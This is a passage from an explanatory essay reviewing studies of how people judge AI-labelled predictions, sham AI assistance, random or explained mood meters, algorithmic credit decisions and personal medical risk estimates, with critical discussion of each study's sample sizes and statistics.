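The link with paranormal belief is harder to explain away. The questionnaire covers God, the devil, heaven and life after death as well as black cats and psychics, so a high scorer may just be religious. People who tend to agree with any statement would also score high on both paranormal belief and validity. But the study's gullibility questionnaire is also scored by agreement with statements, and it showed no clear link with belief in the predictions. A habit of agreeing is therefore unlikely to explain all of the overlap, and Lee and colleagues' explanation may account for some of it.

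The results would have been much easier to interpret with two more groups, one given a real forecast computed from their play and the other a text that the researchers openly described as generic. If the real forecast had scored 6 and the generic text 3, we would know that people respond to actual personalisation and to honest labels, even if a lie can mislead them. If all the versions had scored 5, the case for uncritical belief would be far stronger.

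The predictions were also descriptions of character that ended with a vague forecast. Readers can't compare numerical risks with their memories, which may make the numbers easier or harder to believe. The experiment didn't use numbers, so we can't tell which from its results.

### What the word "AI" adds

The investment experiment also can't show whether "AI" made the text more believable than no label, because every prediction had a named source. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) summarises two studies that changed the label but not the product. Langer and co-workers found that people thought a system more complex and competent when it was called "AI" than when it was called a "computer", although in some uses the word made it seem less fair and less trustworthy. Leffrang and Mueller found that labelling an ordinary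 statistical model "AI" changed people's perceptions of it but not how far they followed its advice.

The label can also reduce belief. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) showed people a news article about universal basic income and found that they thought it less accurate if it carried an AI label. This result may not apply to forecasts. Readers may worry that a chatbot has made up the facts in a news story, yet assume that computers are good at finding patterns in data.

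*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) examined how people respond to advice from chatbots that tend to agree with their users. Telling people that the adviser was an AI changed neither their opinion of it nor how much its advice influenced them. More detailed warnings about its tendency to agree changed their opinion but did not reliably reduce its influence. With Leffrang and Mueller's statistical model, too, people's views changed while their behaviour stayed much the same.

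People are known to be reluctant to use AI for personal matters. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, which found that people preferred AI to a human only when they thought it more capable and did not feel that the task needed personalisation. In medical decisions, for instance, they might turn AI down even if it was more accurate. The experiment with investors is consistent with this reluctance because it compared AI with astrology and a personality test, not with a human adviser. People can find AI more believable than a horoscope and still prefer a doctor's judgement.

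### Acting on a prediction that nobody made

People risk nothing by agreeing that a prediction is convincing. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) put small amounts of real money at stake and included the random comparison that the investment experiment lacked. Its four studies, with 1,305 people, used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about what to do when someone has already predicted your choice.

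The participant sees two boxes. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers tell her that an AI system has already predicted her choice, although no AI made any prediction. They say that Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted she would take both. Her choice can't change the contents, so taking both boxes always brings $1 more than taking Box B alone.

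In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the guaranteed dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had supposedly filled the box. In the second study, 42% to 45% gave it up with the AI and about 15% with a random device. Chatting briefly with a real language model beforehand made no difference.

Some philosophers defend leaving the dollar, because a person who takes only Box B has evidence that a good predictor foresaw it. If she believes the AI is right with probability *p*, then by this reasoning Box B alone is worth 3*p* dollars on average, and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*). Taking only Box B is therefore better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. Participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and at that level even this reasoning favours taking both boxes.

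People who left the dollar did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took it, so perceived accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Naito and Shirado suggest that some people also feel bound to act as they expect themselves to. Confusion may explain part of the behaviour, since some participants left the dollar even with a random wheel, when they had nothing to gain by it, but it can hardly explain the difference in behaviour between the wheel and the AI. Poor understanding of AI was not the cause either, because participants with higher AI literacy were more likely to leave the dollar.

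A third study replaced the boxes with everyday scenarios, such as a job interview, and added a human expert. People made the equivalent choice in 11% of cases when there was no prediction, in 27% when an invented prediction was attributed to an AI, and in 37% when it was attributed to a human expert. The somewhat larger effect of the human expert counts against any explanation that depends on a special superstition about machines, and it fits the preference for humans in the meta-analysis.

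In the last study, participants played five rounds and saw the supposed prediction after each one. For one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Anyone in that group who took only Box B got nothing and saw that the AI had been wrong. Many switched, but 31% still took only Box B in the fifth round, about twice the share who did so with the random device in the earlier study. Over the five rounds, the AI's accuracy across both groups rose from 51% to 59% because participants adjusted to its predictions, which never changed. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the system was learning.

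### Help from an AI that isn't there

If a sham prediction can change a choice, sham assistance might also change how well people perform. The changes it causes in expectation, experience or performance are called the AI placebo effect. The name comes from medicine, where patients can feel better after a sugar pill because they expect it to work.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble letters into words. They recruited 369 people for their first experiment and included the 255 who followed the instructions well enough. One group expected no help. They told a second group that the puzzles would get easier after errors and harder after correct answers. They told a third that an AI would use a webcam to read stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, and would adjust the difficulty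 to suit them. In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

The group with the error-based system expected to do better than the others and still thought afterwards that they had. The webcam story had no clear effect on how well people expected to do or thought they had done. Both the error-based and webcam groups were more inclined than the control group to say that the puzzles had adapted well. The error-based group could have checked this, since a mistake should have led to an easier word, but most seem not to have noticed that it didn't.

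For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 100 people and kept 75. Each person did 40 puzzles with the webcam "AI" and 40 without it, so they could compare the two. Participants expected to solve about three more puzzles with the AI, but they solved practically the same number either way. Their forecast for the AI condition was almost exactly right, but they had underestimated how well they would do alone.

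People who expected a larger benefit tended to improve more with the sham AI, but the correlation was modest (*r* = 0.28). This might mean that strong expectations help, but participants made their second forecast after finishing the first set of puzzles, so they may also have learned something about how well they were performing that day.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to produce the opposite effect in *AI enhances our performance*. They tested 66 people in a laboratory and kept the data from 64. A letter flashed on the screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants had to say which of two similar letters, such as E or F, they had seen. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adapt the pace to their stress. Some participants read that the system was reliable and had improved performance, while others read that it was unreliable and had made earlier users perform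 worse and feel more stressed.

Even the second group expected to do better with the AI. The researchers then repeated the negative description online with 90 people, asking only for expectations. Half of them had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could continue. Those who had to answer the questions expected hardly any more correct answers with the AI than without it, while the others expected about 20 more out of 200. Expectations may therefore have stayed high partly because people didn't read the negative description carefully. But even those who had understood it expected the AI to make them somewhat faster.

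In the laboratory, participants responded a little faster and more accurately when the screen said that the AI was active. This is the main evidence that a sham AI can improve performance. Von Felten and colleagues looked for a similar effect with an ordinary computer mouse. Their 28 participants, all students, clicked on targets of different sizes and distances, once with no supposed help, once with "predictive AI" supposedly steering the cursor, and once with a fake sensor under the left hand. The researchers staged a small set-up error to make the software more believable, and none of the participants suspected a trick.

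| Study | People's own estimates (sham AI / no AI) | Measured performance (sham AI / no AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | 24.4 / 21.1 of 40 puzzles | 61.2% / 60.8% solved |
| Kloft and colleagues, laboratory | 142 / 130 of 200 letters | 90.1% / 89.4% correct; 604 / 611 milliseconds |
| von Felten and colleagues | 5.6 / 3.6 on a 7-point scale | about 5.6 / 5.5 bits per second, a combined measure of speed and accuracy |

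The estimates in the letter task average forecasts made beforehand and judgements made afterwards. The other two studies' figures are forecasts only.

### Why expectations rose and performance mostly did not

Expectations are easy to change because they depend directly on the description. A participant who reads that one condition has AI support and another has none can guess which one should go better, especially if she tries both. Performance also depends on skill. Believing in an AI won't help someone find a word she can't find on her own, and students who have used a mouse for years may have little room to improve. Extra attention is more likely to help when a letter appears for a twentieth of a second. Kloft and colleagues fitted a model of decision-making to the response times and concluded that people gathered information faster when they thought the AI was on. They suggest that greater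 confidence may be the reason.

The difference between the studies may also be smaller than it looks. The gain in the letter task was seven milliseconds, compared with 23 milliseconds from having practised in the first half. The standardised gain was 0.12, which is very small. A simple before-and-after comparison would need about 540 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the mouse study had 28. Its null result rules out a large benefit from a sham AI, but not one this small.

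The positive result is also in some doubt. With the 58 people whose response times Kloft and colleagues used, an average difference of 0.12 would arise by chance about one time in three. Their analysis reached a much firmer conclusion by using more than 22,000 individual responses. But their model of speed let people differ in how fast they were, not in how much the sham AI helped them, which can make an average effect look more certain than it is. The improvement also appeared whether or not participants later said they had believed in the AI. This is some evidence against a placebo effect, though these participants, like Forer's students, may have understated their belief once they knew about the trick.

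Participants in the mouse study did not rate the AI versions any better on standard questionnaires about workload and usability. The version with the hand sensor scored about ten points lower on a 100-point usability scale, though the difference was statistically significant in only some tests. In interviews, however, many participants described the "predictive AI" mouse as smoother or faster, although the mouse had not changed. One was pleased not to have to make such large hand movements.

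A sham AI could do more harm by changing people's decisions than by failing to speed up their reactions. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment by Villa and co-workers in which people with high expectations of a non-existent AI aid took greater risks. If this happens outside the laboratory, a person who wrongly thinks an AI is monitoring her health might take more risks with her health.

### False readings of one's own body

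Kosch and colleagues mention studies by Hollis and by Costa, each with co-workers, in which people received made-up positive feedback about bodily signals such as heart rate or skin conductance. The feedback influenced the emotions people reported, and in Costa's work it could reduce anxiety. Duarte and a co-author found a physical effect as well, with players' heart rates rising when a game gave their character special powers that did nothing.

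A false reading of stress or calm may change the feeling that its recipient would use to judge it, just as the astrological profiles changed how dominant their readers said they were. If a wristband wrongly shows a nervous man a steady pulse, he may relax, notice that he feels calm, and conclude that the reading was right.

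## How users judge a score that comes without an explanation

A user who sees only a score has few ways to judge it. They can consider who produced it, compare it with what they already believed, or change their answers to see whether the score changes. These checks are sensible, but a worthless system can pass all of them. A small study of a fake mood meter shows how this can happen.

### A mood meter that moved at random

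In *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017), 12 people wrote about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge on the page moved. A caption said the gauge showed an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was.

In fact, each word of more than four letters moved the gauge up or down at random, whatever the word meant, with a slight bias that made it drift slowly towards one end. Short words such as "is" and "the" did not move it, so it seemed to skip words that carry no emotion.

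The participants then rated the gauge's accuracy from 1 to 7. The median rating was 5, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people called it accurate as inaccurate. The participants knew their own moods, so they could judge the gauge much better than a patient can judge a ten-year forecast.

Many participants tested the gauge as they wrote. One typed "father" and "trust", saw it rise both times, and wrote that it was "obviously thinking family = nice". But a random gauge would rise both times about one time in four, so if all 12 people had tried this, about three would have seen the same result. Typing the same word five times would have been a better test, because a random gauge has only a 1 in 16 chance of moving the same way every time.

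Another participant added a couple of positive words to a gloomy text. The gauge hardly moved, and the participant found this "somewhat impressive", presumably because the text as a whole was still gloomy. A rise could have looked like a success too, in which case the test couldn't have shown that the gauge was fake.

When the gauge was clearly wrong, some people made excuses for it. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with." Another first called it somewhat inaccurate because one of the three events had been negative, but then reasoned that the other two had been very positive and decided it was "rather accurate."

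Three participants wrote as if the gauge could detect how they really felt, beyond what their words expressed. One thought the text was only slightly negative, but the gauge showed the most negative reading. This participant agreed that the writing alone should have scored closer to neutral, but added that the week had been emotionally hard. Someone who reasons this way can accept almost any reading as correct, because a mismatch with the text can be taken as a sign that the gauge detected a deeper feeling.

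### What 12 people can prove

Springer and colleagues say that 12 people are far too few for an accurate estimate, and that they report the ratings only "to satisfy curiosity". The first four were contacts of the researchers, who changed the system after each one to fix the flaws that person had noticed, so those four rated slightly different gauges. The other eight were volunteers from Reddit.

Luck could also explain much of the result. The gauge drifted towards one end or the other, so about half the people with a clearly good or bad story would have seen it end up on the correct side and had some reason to call it accurate. Among 12 people, "nearly twice as many" must mean a split of something like seven to four. If everyone with an opinion had tossed a coin, a split at least that favourable would have come up more than a quarter of the time.

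The pilot shows that people sometimes test a random system, excuse its errors and credit it with insight, but it can't show how common this is or whether people would have rated a working meter any higher. Springer and Whittaker later built a working meter, but none of their follow-ups compared it with the random one.

The working meter added up the weights of the words in an entry, using the 600 words that best predicted mood in 6,249 diary entries by 164 people. On new entries, it accounted for a quarter of the variation in people's mood ratings and was off by an average of about 16 points out of 100. In one follow-up, 74 people gave this meter a median rating of "slightly accurate", the same as the random gauge had received. The two groups had different writing tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that users' accuracy ratings are a poor guide to whether a meter measures anything.

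### What a home-made test can show

Changing the input is still a good idea if the user knows what the result means. For *Trust in Transparency* (Sunny, 2025), seven of the researcher's neighbours and friends tried a simulated loan system. One found that it approved an application with an income of 30,000 but rejected one with 25,000. This is evidence that the system personalises its decisions, but not that they are accurate, because it doesn't show whether people with the lower income are more likely to default.

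Likewise, if a user of a heart calculator raises her age from 50 to 60, a good model should give a higher percentage, but so will one that doubles everybody's risk. She can discover that a calculator ignores her answers, as Model C in the first section did, but not whether it is well calibrated.

In the largest study where researchers asked, 17 of 41 people said they had changed their writing to influence the working mood meter. Doing so made no clear difference to how accurate they thought the meter was.

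### Letting software describe one's personality

People may even defer to software about their own character. Springer and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Warshaw and co-workers of KnowMe, a program that inferred personality traits from a person's social media posts and described them in a short paragraph. The researchers told users only that the program analysed their choice of words and related this to established personality surveys. Some users found the program more credible than their own account of themselves. One said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am."

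Users could correct the paragraph but hesitated to, even when they disagreed with it or thought it made them look bad. Some called its accuracy "eerie", given how little information it was based on.

Deferring to KnowMe was more reasonable than deferring to the random gauge, because KnowMe analysed people's own posts and people can be wrong about their own personalities. But a short paragraph about someone's character is the kind of text that produces the Barnum effect.

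Springer and colleagues suggest that people who get no explanation rely on cues such as the prestige of the company behind the system. They draw on a theory of persuasion in which people sometimes weigh an argument carefully and sometimes use shortcuts, such as who is speaking. The mood-meter pilot didn't vary the source, so it can't test this idea. The invented investment predictions are better evidence, since people found them less convincing when they were attributed to astrology.

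For risk scores, reputation may be the best cue available. A patient can't validate QRISK3 herself, but UK guidelines recommend it. If they recommend it because of its test results, and she trusts it because they recommend it, her trust depends indirectly on measured accuracy.

### When the output matches what people expected

In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 41 people recruited online wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience while the working meter rated their text. A randomly chosen group saw only the gauge. The others also saw the words the meter used, highlighted in green, yellow, orange or red to show how positive or negative each word's weight was.

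Afterwards, everyone rated how positive their text was and how positive the meter had judged it to be, both from 1 to 7. The gap between the two is a measure of how far the meter departed from what the writer expected. Among people who saw only the gauge, this gap almost completely determined how accurate they thought the meter was (*r* = −0.90). With the highlighting, the relationship nearly disappeared (*r* = −0.18). The regression equation that Springer and Whittaker fitted gives these predicted accuracy ratings:

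| Gap between writer and meter | Gauge only | Gauge and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 point | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 points | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 points | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The explanation made the meter look worse to people who agreed with it and better to people who didn't. The exact figures are uncertain because the study had only 41 people, and two of the published p-values don't match the standard errors printed beside them. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who sees only the gauge has a single result to judge, while someone who sees the highlighting can check dozens of words.

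The meter obviously misjudged some of those words. One person had written "I was not thrilled", and the meter counted "thrilled" as very positive. *What Are You Hiding?* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), a shorter report on the same 41 people, quotes another user's complaint: "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green". The weights came from 164 other people, most of whom presumably felt better about family. The highlighting correctly showed this user that the meter was less personal than it seemed.

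With highlighting, people whose meter was badly wrong could at least see that its method was sensible. Without highlighting, some of these people guessed that the meter was reacting to their typing speed. Overall, highlighting moved opinions towards the middle of the scale, which was probably right for a meter of this quality.

Highlighting could also make people doubt the meter when it was right. Several of the 12 students interviewed were puzzled that the meter counted the word "I" as slightly negative. Earlier research had linked frequent use of "I" to depression and low mood, but the students had no way of knowing this.

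### Why a surprise calls for an explanation

These results fit a more general account, in which people accept an output that matches their expectations and question one that doesn't. Kizilcec (2016) had already tested this with essay grades in *How Much Information?*. The participants, 103 students according to the marketing information service WARC, were taking a course on the online platform Coursera, where students mark one another's work. They were told different amounts about how the grading algorithm worked.

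Students who got a lower grade than they had expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of the grading. Their trust fell again when the explanation contained too much information. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of explanation made no difference to trust. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much".

The students whose grades disappointed them may have differed from the others in other ways, such as being more confident or less able to judge their own essays. A more recent experiment avoided this problem by choosing at random which participants would get an unexpected result. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, sent 227 single people to an invented dating site. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, the site asked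 about their interests and what they looked for in others, then said that it normally found five "Top Picks" for each user. Some participants got five, while others got two or ten. Participants also got a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a brief one or none.

People who got the five matches they were promised trusted the site without needing to know how it worked. Those who got two wanted a detailed explanation. Those who got ten also wanted an explanation, though the researchers had expected them to be happy and ask no questions. Penn State's summary says a simple explanation was enough to increase this last group's trust, but the paper's abstract says detailed explanations worked better after any surprise, good or bad, and brief ones worked better when the site did as promised. With about 25 people in each of the nine groups, the study is probably too small to settle the difference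 between brief and detailed explanations.

The dating-site experiment measured the effect of surprise, not of error, because a site that finds ten matches is no more or less accurate than one that finds five. The two were hard to separate in the mood-meter studies, because a writer who disagreed with the meter about her own mood was probably right. A risk score, however, can surprise someone and still be correct. If surprise is what makes people question a score, they are least likely to catch errors that match their expectations. For example, a man who feels healthy may expect a low heart risk. If he has left his cholesterol blank and gets a reassuring 4%, he probably won't question it, whereas a correct 15% might lead him to look for faults in the calculator.

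### Do explanations raise trust?

People tend to think they will prefer a system that explains itself. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) reports on 74 people who gave usable answers, out of 100 recruited. Participants first saw an animation of each version of the mood meter, with Latin filler text so that nobody could judge it by individual words. They expected the version with highlighting to be slightly more accurate, rating it 4.57 out of 7 compared with 4.24 for the version without.

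They then wrote a text with each version, half of them starting with the plain gauge. The advantage disappeared, as 37 people preferred the highlighting and 37 preferred the plain gauge. Trust and perceived accuracy did not differ significantly either. Thirteen people said the highlighting was distracting, although a standard workload questionnaire found no difference. One had written about feeling "isolated", saw that the meter had marked this word as unimportant, and "couldn't get past that".

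About a quarter of the people who chose the plain gauge gave the mistaken reason that it considered the whole text, not just individual words. Both versions used the same word weights, but the plain one hid them. Hiding the weights made the gauge seem smarter to these people, much as the random gauge had seemed to read its users' minds.

Professionals in a sleep study responded more favourably. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight trained scorers to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. An AI suggested where the arousals were. One version gave only the suggestions, and the other also showed how confident the AI was and which signals had influenced it.

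On a scale from 1 to 10, the scorers rated their trust in the AI at 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them. They rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, so on average they trusted the explained AI slightly more than themselves. All eight said the explanations helped them check the suggestions. Eight people is a very small sample, but unlike most participants in this field's studies, they were experienced professionals doing their usual job.

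It is unclear whether the difference between the two studies comes from the users, the task or the explanations. The highlighting exposed crude errors that any reader could recognise. The sleep AI's explanations were graphs of relevant signals, which may have looked more impressive and been harder to fault.

### Explanations that contain no information

An explanation can also increase trust without giving people any information. "Your risk is 12% because our AI has analysed your health profile" sounds like an explanation, but the same sentence would fit any percentage. The caption under the random mood meter was just as uninformative, and it was also untrue.

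There is little direct evidence on such explanations. Springer and Whittaker mention one study in which animations that only simulated transparency made people overconfident in a system, even when it made errors. In another, people were more satisfied with their news feed when they had placebo controls, which appear to adjust the feed but don't. Neither study compared an empty sentence with no sentence. Everyone in the mood-meter pilot saw the caption, so we can't tell how much the caption contributed.

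A user can often recognise an empty explanation by asking whether a different score would have come with a different explanation. The highlighted words pass this check because another text would have been coloured differently. But an explanation can pass and still barely help the user decide whether the score is right.

### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

The sleep study measured accuracy as well as trust, and the accuracy results are much less encouraging. Kraft and colleagues combined the scorers' unaided marks with those of an earlier expert to decide which arousals were genuine, and counted 76 in the two recordings they used. Working alone, the eight scorers marked an average of 51 of these, along with 56 events that did not count as genuine. After going through the AI's suggestions, they averaged 64 genuine events and 90 others, a gain of about 13 correct marks and 34 wrong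 ones.

Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers could not reliably tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. These totals combine the explained and unexplained versions, so they don't show that explanations made this harder. The standard for correctness came largely from the scorers' own unaided work, which makes it harder for AI help to look useful. Experts also disagree so much about arousals that any standard is debatable.

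The explained version did better against a different standard, the marks the researchers had used to train the AI. When scorers used the AI to check their own work, those with explanations reached 90% of the AI's own score on average, compared with 69% without. But closeness to the AI's score may just mean that people accepted more of its suggestions. Each version also came with a different patient's recording, so part of the difference may come from the patients. When scorers had the AI's help from the start, their uncorrected scores were slightly lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58).

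One scorer said that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly. On those two recordings, 35% of its suggestions were right by the consensus standard and 62% by the standard used to train it. The scorer accepted so many suggestions that the final tally was 75 genuine events and 236 false ones. In a later session with the unexplained version, the scorer looked only at the places the AI had marked and finished in five minutes, compared with a median of 18. The AI happened to perform well on that recording, and the scorer's total was closer to the correct number than anyone else's.

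A much larger experiment on spotting errors comes from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial services in the UK. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 adults five fictional credit applications and an algorithm's decision on each. Participants knew the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for correctly accepting or challenging its decisions.

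Two of the decisions were correct, and three were wrongful rejections. In one rejection, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection case that didn't appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it had used only past debt collection and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it had left out an income of £280,000.

Everyone got some kind of explanation. One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm. A second saw which items had affected the decision and in which direction. A third saw a combination of the two, and a fourth saw that combination plus the exact rule behind the decision.

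| | Data list | Important items | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the five decisions judged correctly | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Spotted the wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Spotted reliance on one item | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Spotted the ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt able to challenge a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

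People who learned more about the algorithm's reasoning felt more confident but found fewer of its mistakes, and those who saw the exact rule found the fewest. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people checked whether the algorithm had followed the rule but forgot to ask whether the rule was any good. They still spotted wrong data about as often as people who saw only the data list, so they had not simply become more willing to accept everything.

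The two errors of reasoning are debatable, however. The researchers called a rejection wrong when it conflicted with their own prediction of who would miss a payment, but a sensible person might refuse credit to someone with a history of debt collection, whatever their income. Every group also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show that a decision without one would have been better. Feeling able to challenge an algorithm also differs from trusting it, although both can give people a false sense of security.

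The wrong data was the only error that participants could check directly, by comparing two entries. Similarly, if a page lists the answers behind a patient's 12% heart risk score, she may notice that it wrongly records her as a smoker. But she can't tell from those answers whether the model gives smoking the right weight.

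## When people doubt numerical estimates of their own risk

Many people accept an invented forecast of how they will invest, but they are often less willing to believe a risk percentage from a tested medical model. They can repeat the number correctly and still believe their own risk is different.

### Remembering a number without adopting it

The best overview is *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, in which Bayne, Fairey and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies that gave people an estimate of their future cancer risk. Most of the studies used the Gail model, a standard American calculator for breast cancer. In three studies, participants had to repeat their number straight afterwards, and 87% got it exactly right, but fewer than half believed it was their own risk.

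That second finding comes from only two studies. In one, Lipkus and co-workers told women their ten-year risk of breast cancer, which averaged less than 3%. Among the 102 who remembered their number, 17% put their own risk within half a percentage point of it, 71% thought their risk was higher and 12% thought it was lower. In the other study, Weinstein and co-workers gave patients an estimate of their colon cancer risk. When asked what they believed their risk was, 45% gave the same number, 47% a higher one and 8% a lower one.

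A third study asked a less demanding question: in a follow-up call, women said how their actual risk compared with the estimate. Of these women, 53% said it was "just the same" and 38% thought it was greater. The amount of disbelief therefore depends a lot on how researchers ask, but in all three studies most people who disagreed with the estimate thought their risk was higher.

Disagreeing with an estimate is not the same as ignoring it. In an experiment by Dillard and co-workers, female students first put their risk of breast cancer at 48% on average. The calculator's estimates averaged about 11%, and after seeing them the students lowered their own average to 27%. We can describe this as a weighted average:

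new belief = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × old belief

Here *w* is (48 − 27) / (48 − 11), or about 0.57, so the students moved a little over halfway from 48% to 11%. Others also read about two women and their risk factors. Their average estimate fell from 45% to 17%, so *w* was about 0.82. Bayne and colleagues likewise compare people's responses with Bayesian inference, in which new evidence adjusts an earlier belief without replacing it.

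It can be reasonable for a woman to move her estimate only part of the way toward her score, since she may know something relevant that the calculator doesn't include. But if the calculator is well calibrated, about 11 in 100 women with an average score of 11% will get the disease. If those women believe their risks average 27%, they expect more than twice as many cases as will occur. One woman may be right to think her risk is higher than her score, but the group's average estimate can be right only if the calculator underestimates risk for people like them.

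### How beliefs change over eight weeks

*Risk accuracy of type 2 diabetes in middle aged adults* (Silarova, Douglas and colleagues, 2018) followed 379 people in Cambridgeshire who received an estimate of their lifetime diabetes risk by post. Some estimates were based on genes and others on factors such as age, weight and family history. Participants rated their own risk from 0 to 100 before getting the estimate, straight after reading it and eight weeks later.

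| | Before | Straight after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own figure matched the estimate exactly | 1.3% | 24.7% | 7.3% |
| Own figure was within 5 points of it | 12.9% | 41.1% | 27.2% |
| Median gap among people who had guessed too high | +26 points | +11 points | +19 points |
| Median gap among people who had guessed too low | −10 points | 0 points | −1 point |

The first row overstates people's resistance. Someone who read 23% and later answered 25% counts as inaccurate, though she may have rounded the number or partly forgotten it. The second row is fairer and shows about twice as many accurate people after eight weeks as at the start.

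The last two rows are more surprising because they show the opposite of what we would expect if people simply rejected bad news. People who had guessed too low received bad news and, as a group, accepted it. Those who had guessed too high received good news, but they lowered their estimates only part of the way and then raised them again.

Some of this may be regression to the mean, since a person whose first guess is unusually low for her will tend to guess higher the next time, whatever she reads in between. People who had guessed too high also had much further to move. Despite the median of −1, most people who had guessed too low still disagreed with their estimate eight weeks later, with 55% still below it and 34% now above it.

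Some answers to questions about personal risk may not be real estimates, because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. In *A randomised controlled trial of the effect of providing online risk information*, Masson, Mills and colleagues (2020) asked 1,018 people in the United Kingdom about their ten-year risk of getting one of five common preventable cancers. The median answer was 25%, but the median computed risk was 0.83%. Almost a fifth of participants answered 50%, and nearly as many did so after the trial had given most participants information about their risk.

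Masson and colleagues showed some participants their risk as a pictograph, a grid of small figures with the expected cases coloured in. The share who put their own risk within five points of the computed figure rose from 19% to 49%. The trial's gains in accuracy appeared only among people who were good with numbers, and were gone three months later. Poor understanding and forgetting therefore account for some of what looks like disbelief.

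The model was well calibrated, but its AUC for women was only 0.59, so it was not much better than chance at ranking them by risk. A woman in this trial could therefore reasonably doubt that her score distinguished her from other women her age, but this would not justify a guess of 25%.

### A made-up percentage that people mostly believed

People accept some numbers about their health. In an experiment reported in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) had 3,422 American adults use a mock calculator and imagine that they were checking their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The calculator asked about real risk factors, but the answers did not affect the result. Everyone got a risk of about 2%, with the number of decimal places, from zero to three, chosen at random.

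Participants then rated how believable the number was, from 1 to 6. Whole numbers averaged 4.35, and numbers with one, two and three decimals averaged 4.24, 4.21 and 4.19. The differences were statistically significant but tiny. The number of decimals accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings (partial eta squared 0.003), and the largest gap, between no decimals and three, was 0.13 standard deviations. When participants compared two of the numbers directly, 80% found them equally believable.

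A longer questionnaire made little difference to whether people believed a risk calculator. Believability ratings averaged 4.28 among participants who answered 17 questions and 4.21 among those who answered 11, a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.10). Participants rated the number's accuracy higher with the longer version, but that difference was tiny, though statistically significant. Eleven questions may already have seemed thorough, so we can't infer from this result how people would respond to a questionnaire with only two.

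Decimals made a much bigger difference to memory. About ten minutes later, 93% of people could repeat a whole number exactly, compared with 43% for a number with three decimals. Extra digits can also suggest more certainty than there is. Witteman and colleagues describe a 55-year-old woman who tries two online breast cancer calculators and gets a ten-year risk of 2.1% from one and 5.05399% from the other. The extra decimals make the second result look more exact, but they don't explain why it is more than twice the first.

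Fewer than one person in ten put the kidney cancer figure in the bottom third of the belief scale. The average rating for whole numbers was 67% of the way from the lowest possible rating to the highest. The flattering version of the invented investment prediction was at 68% on its own scale, and the unflattering one at 49%. The questions and participants were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people can find a bare percentage about as believable as a paragraph of flattering prose.

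### What people think the calculation left out

People who reject a risk estimate often say that it ignored something about them. *Belief in numbers* (2013), by Laura Scherer and her co-workers, examines when and why women disbelieved tailored estimates of their breast cancer risk. The study included 690 women who used an online programme about drugs that can lower this risk. The programme gave each woman her estimate and later asked her to report it.

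According to The ASCO Post, 22% of the women who reported a different number from the one they had received did so because they disagreed with it. Another 15% had forgotten the number and 14% had made a rounding error, American Medical News (2013) reports. Scherer later described the share who disagreed as about 20% of the whole sample, in an interview for *To Trust or Not to Trust Your Breast Cancer Risk Calculation* (Glasgow, 2023). Both figures can be right only if nearly all the women reported a different number. If only half did, 22% of them would be 11% of the sample.

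The most common objection was about family history. Some women thought their relatives' cancers put them at higher risk than the calculator estimated, and others thought having no family history should have made their risk very low. A third of the women cited a gut feeling. Scherer told the University of Michigan's Rogel Cancer Center that many expected cancer in distant or male relatives to count, although she thought it did not increase their risk.

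In 2023 she was more sympathetic, telling Glasgow that some of the answers had been "kind of off the wall" but others sounded very reasonable. Women had mentioned smoking, their weight and hormone replacement therapy. These objections raise the reference class problem from the first section, since a calculator that asked about hormones might give them a different number. Such an objection is correct if the missing fact changes how often women like them get cancer, which few people can know without data.

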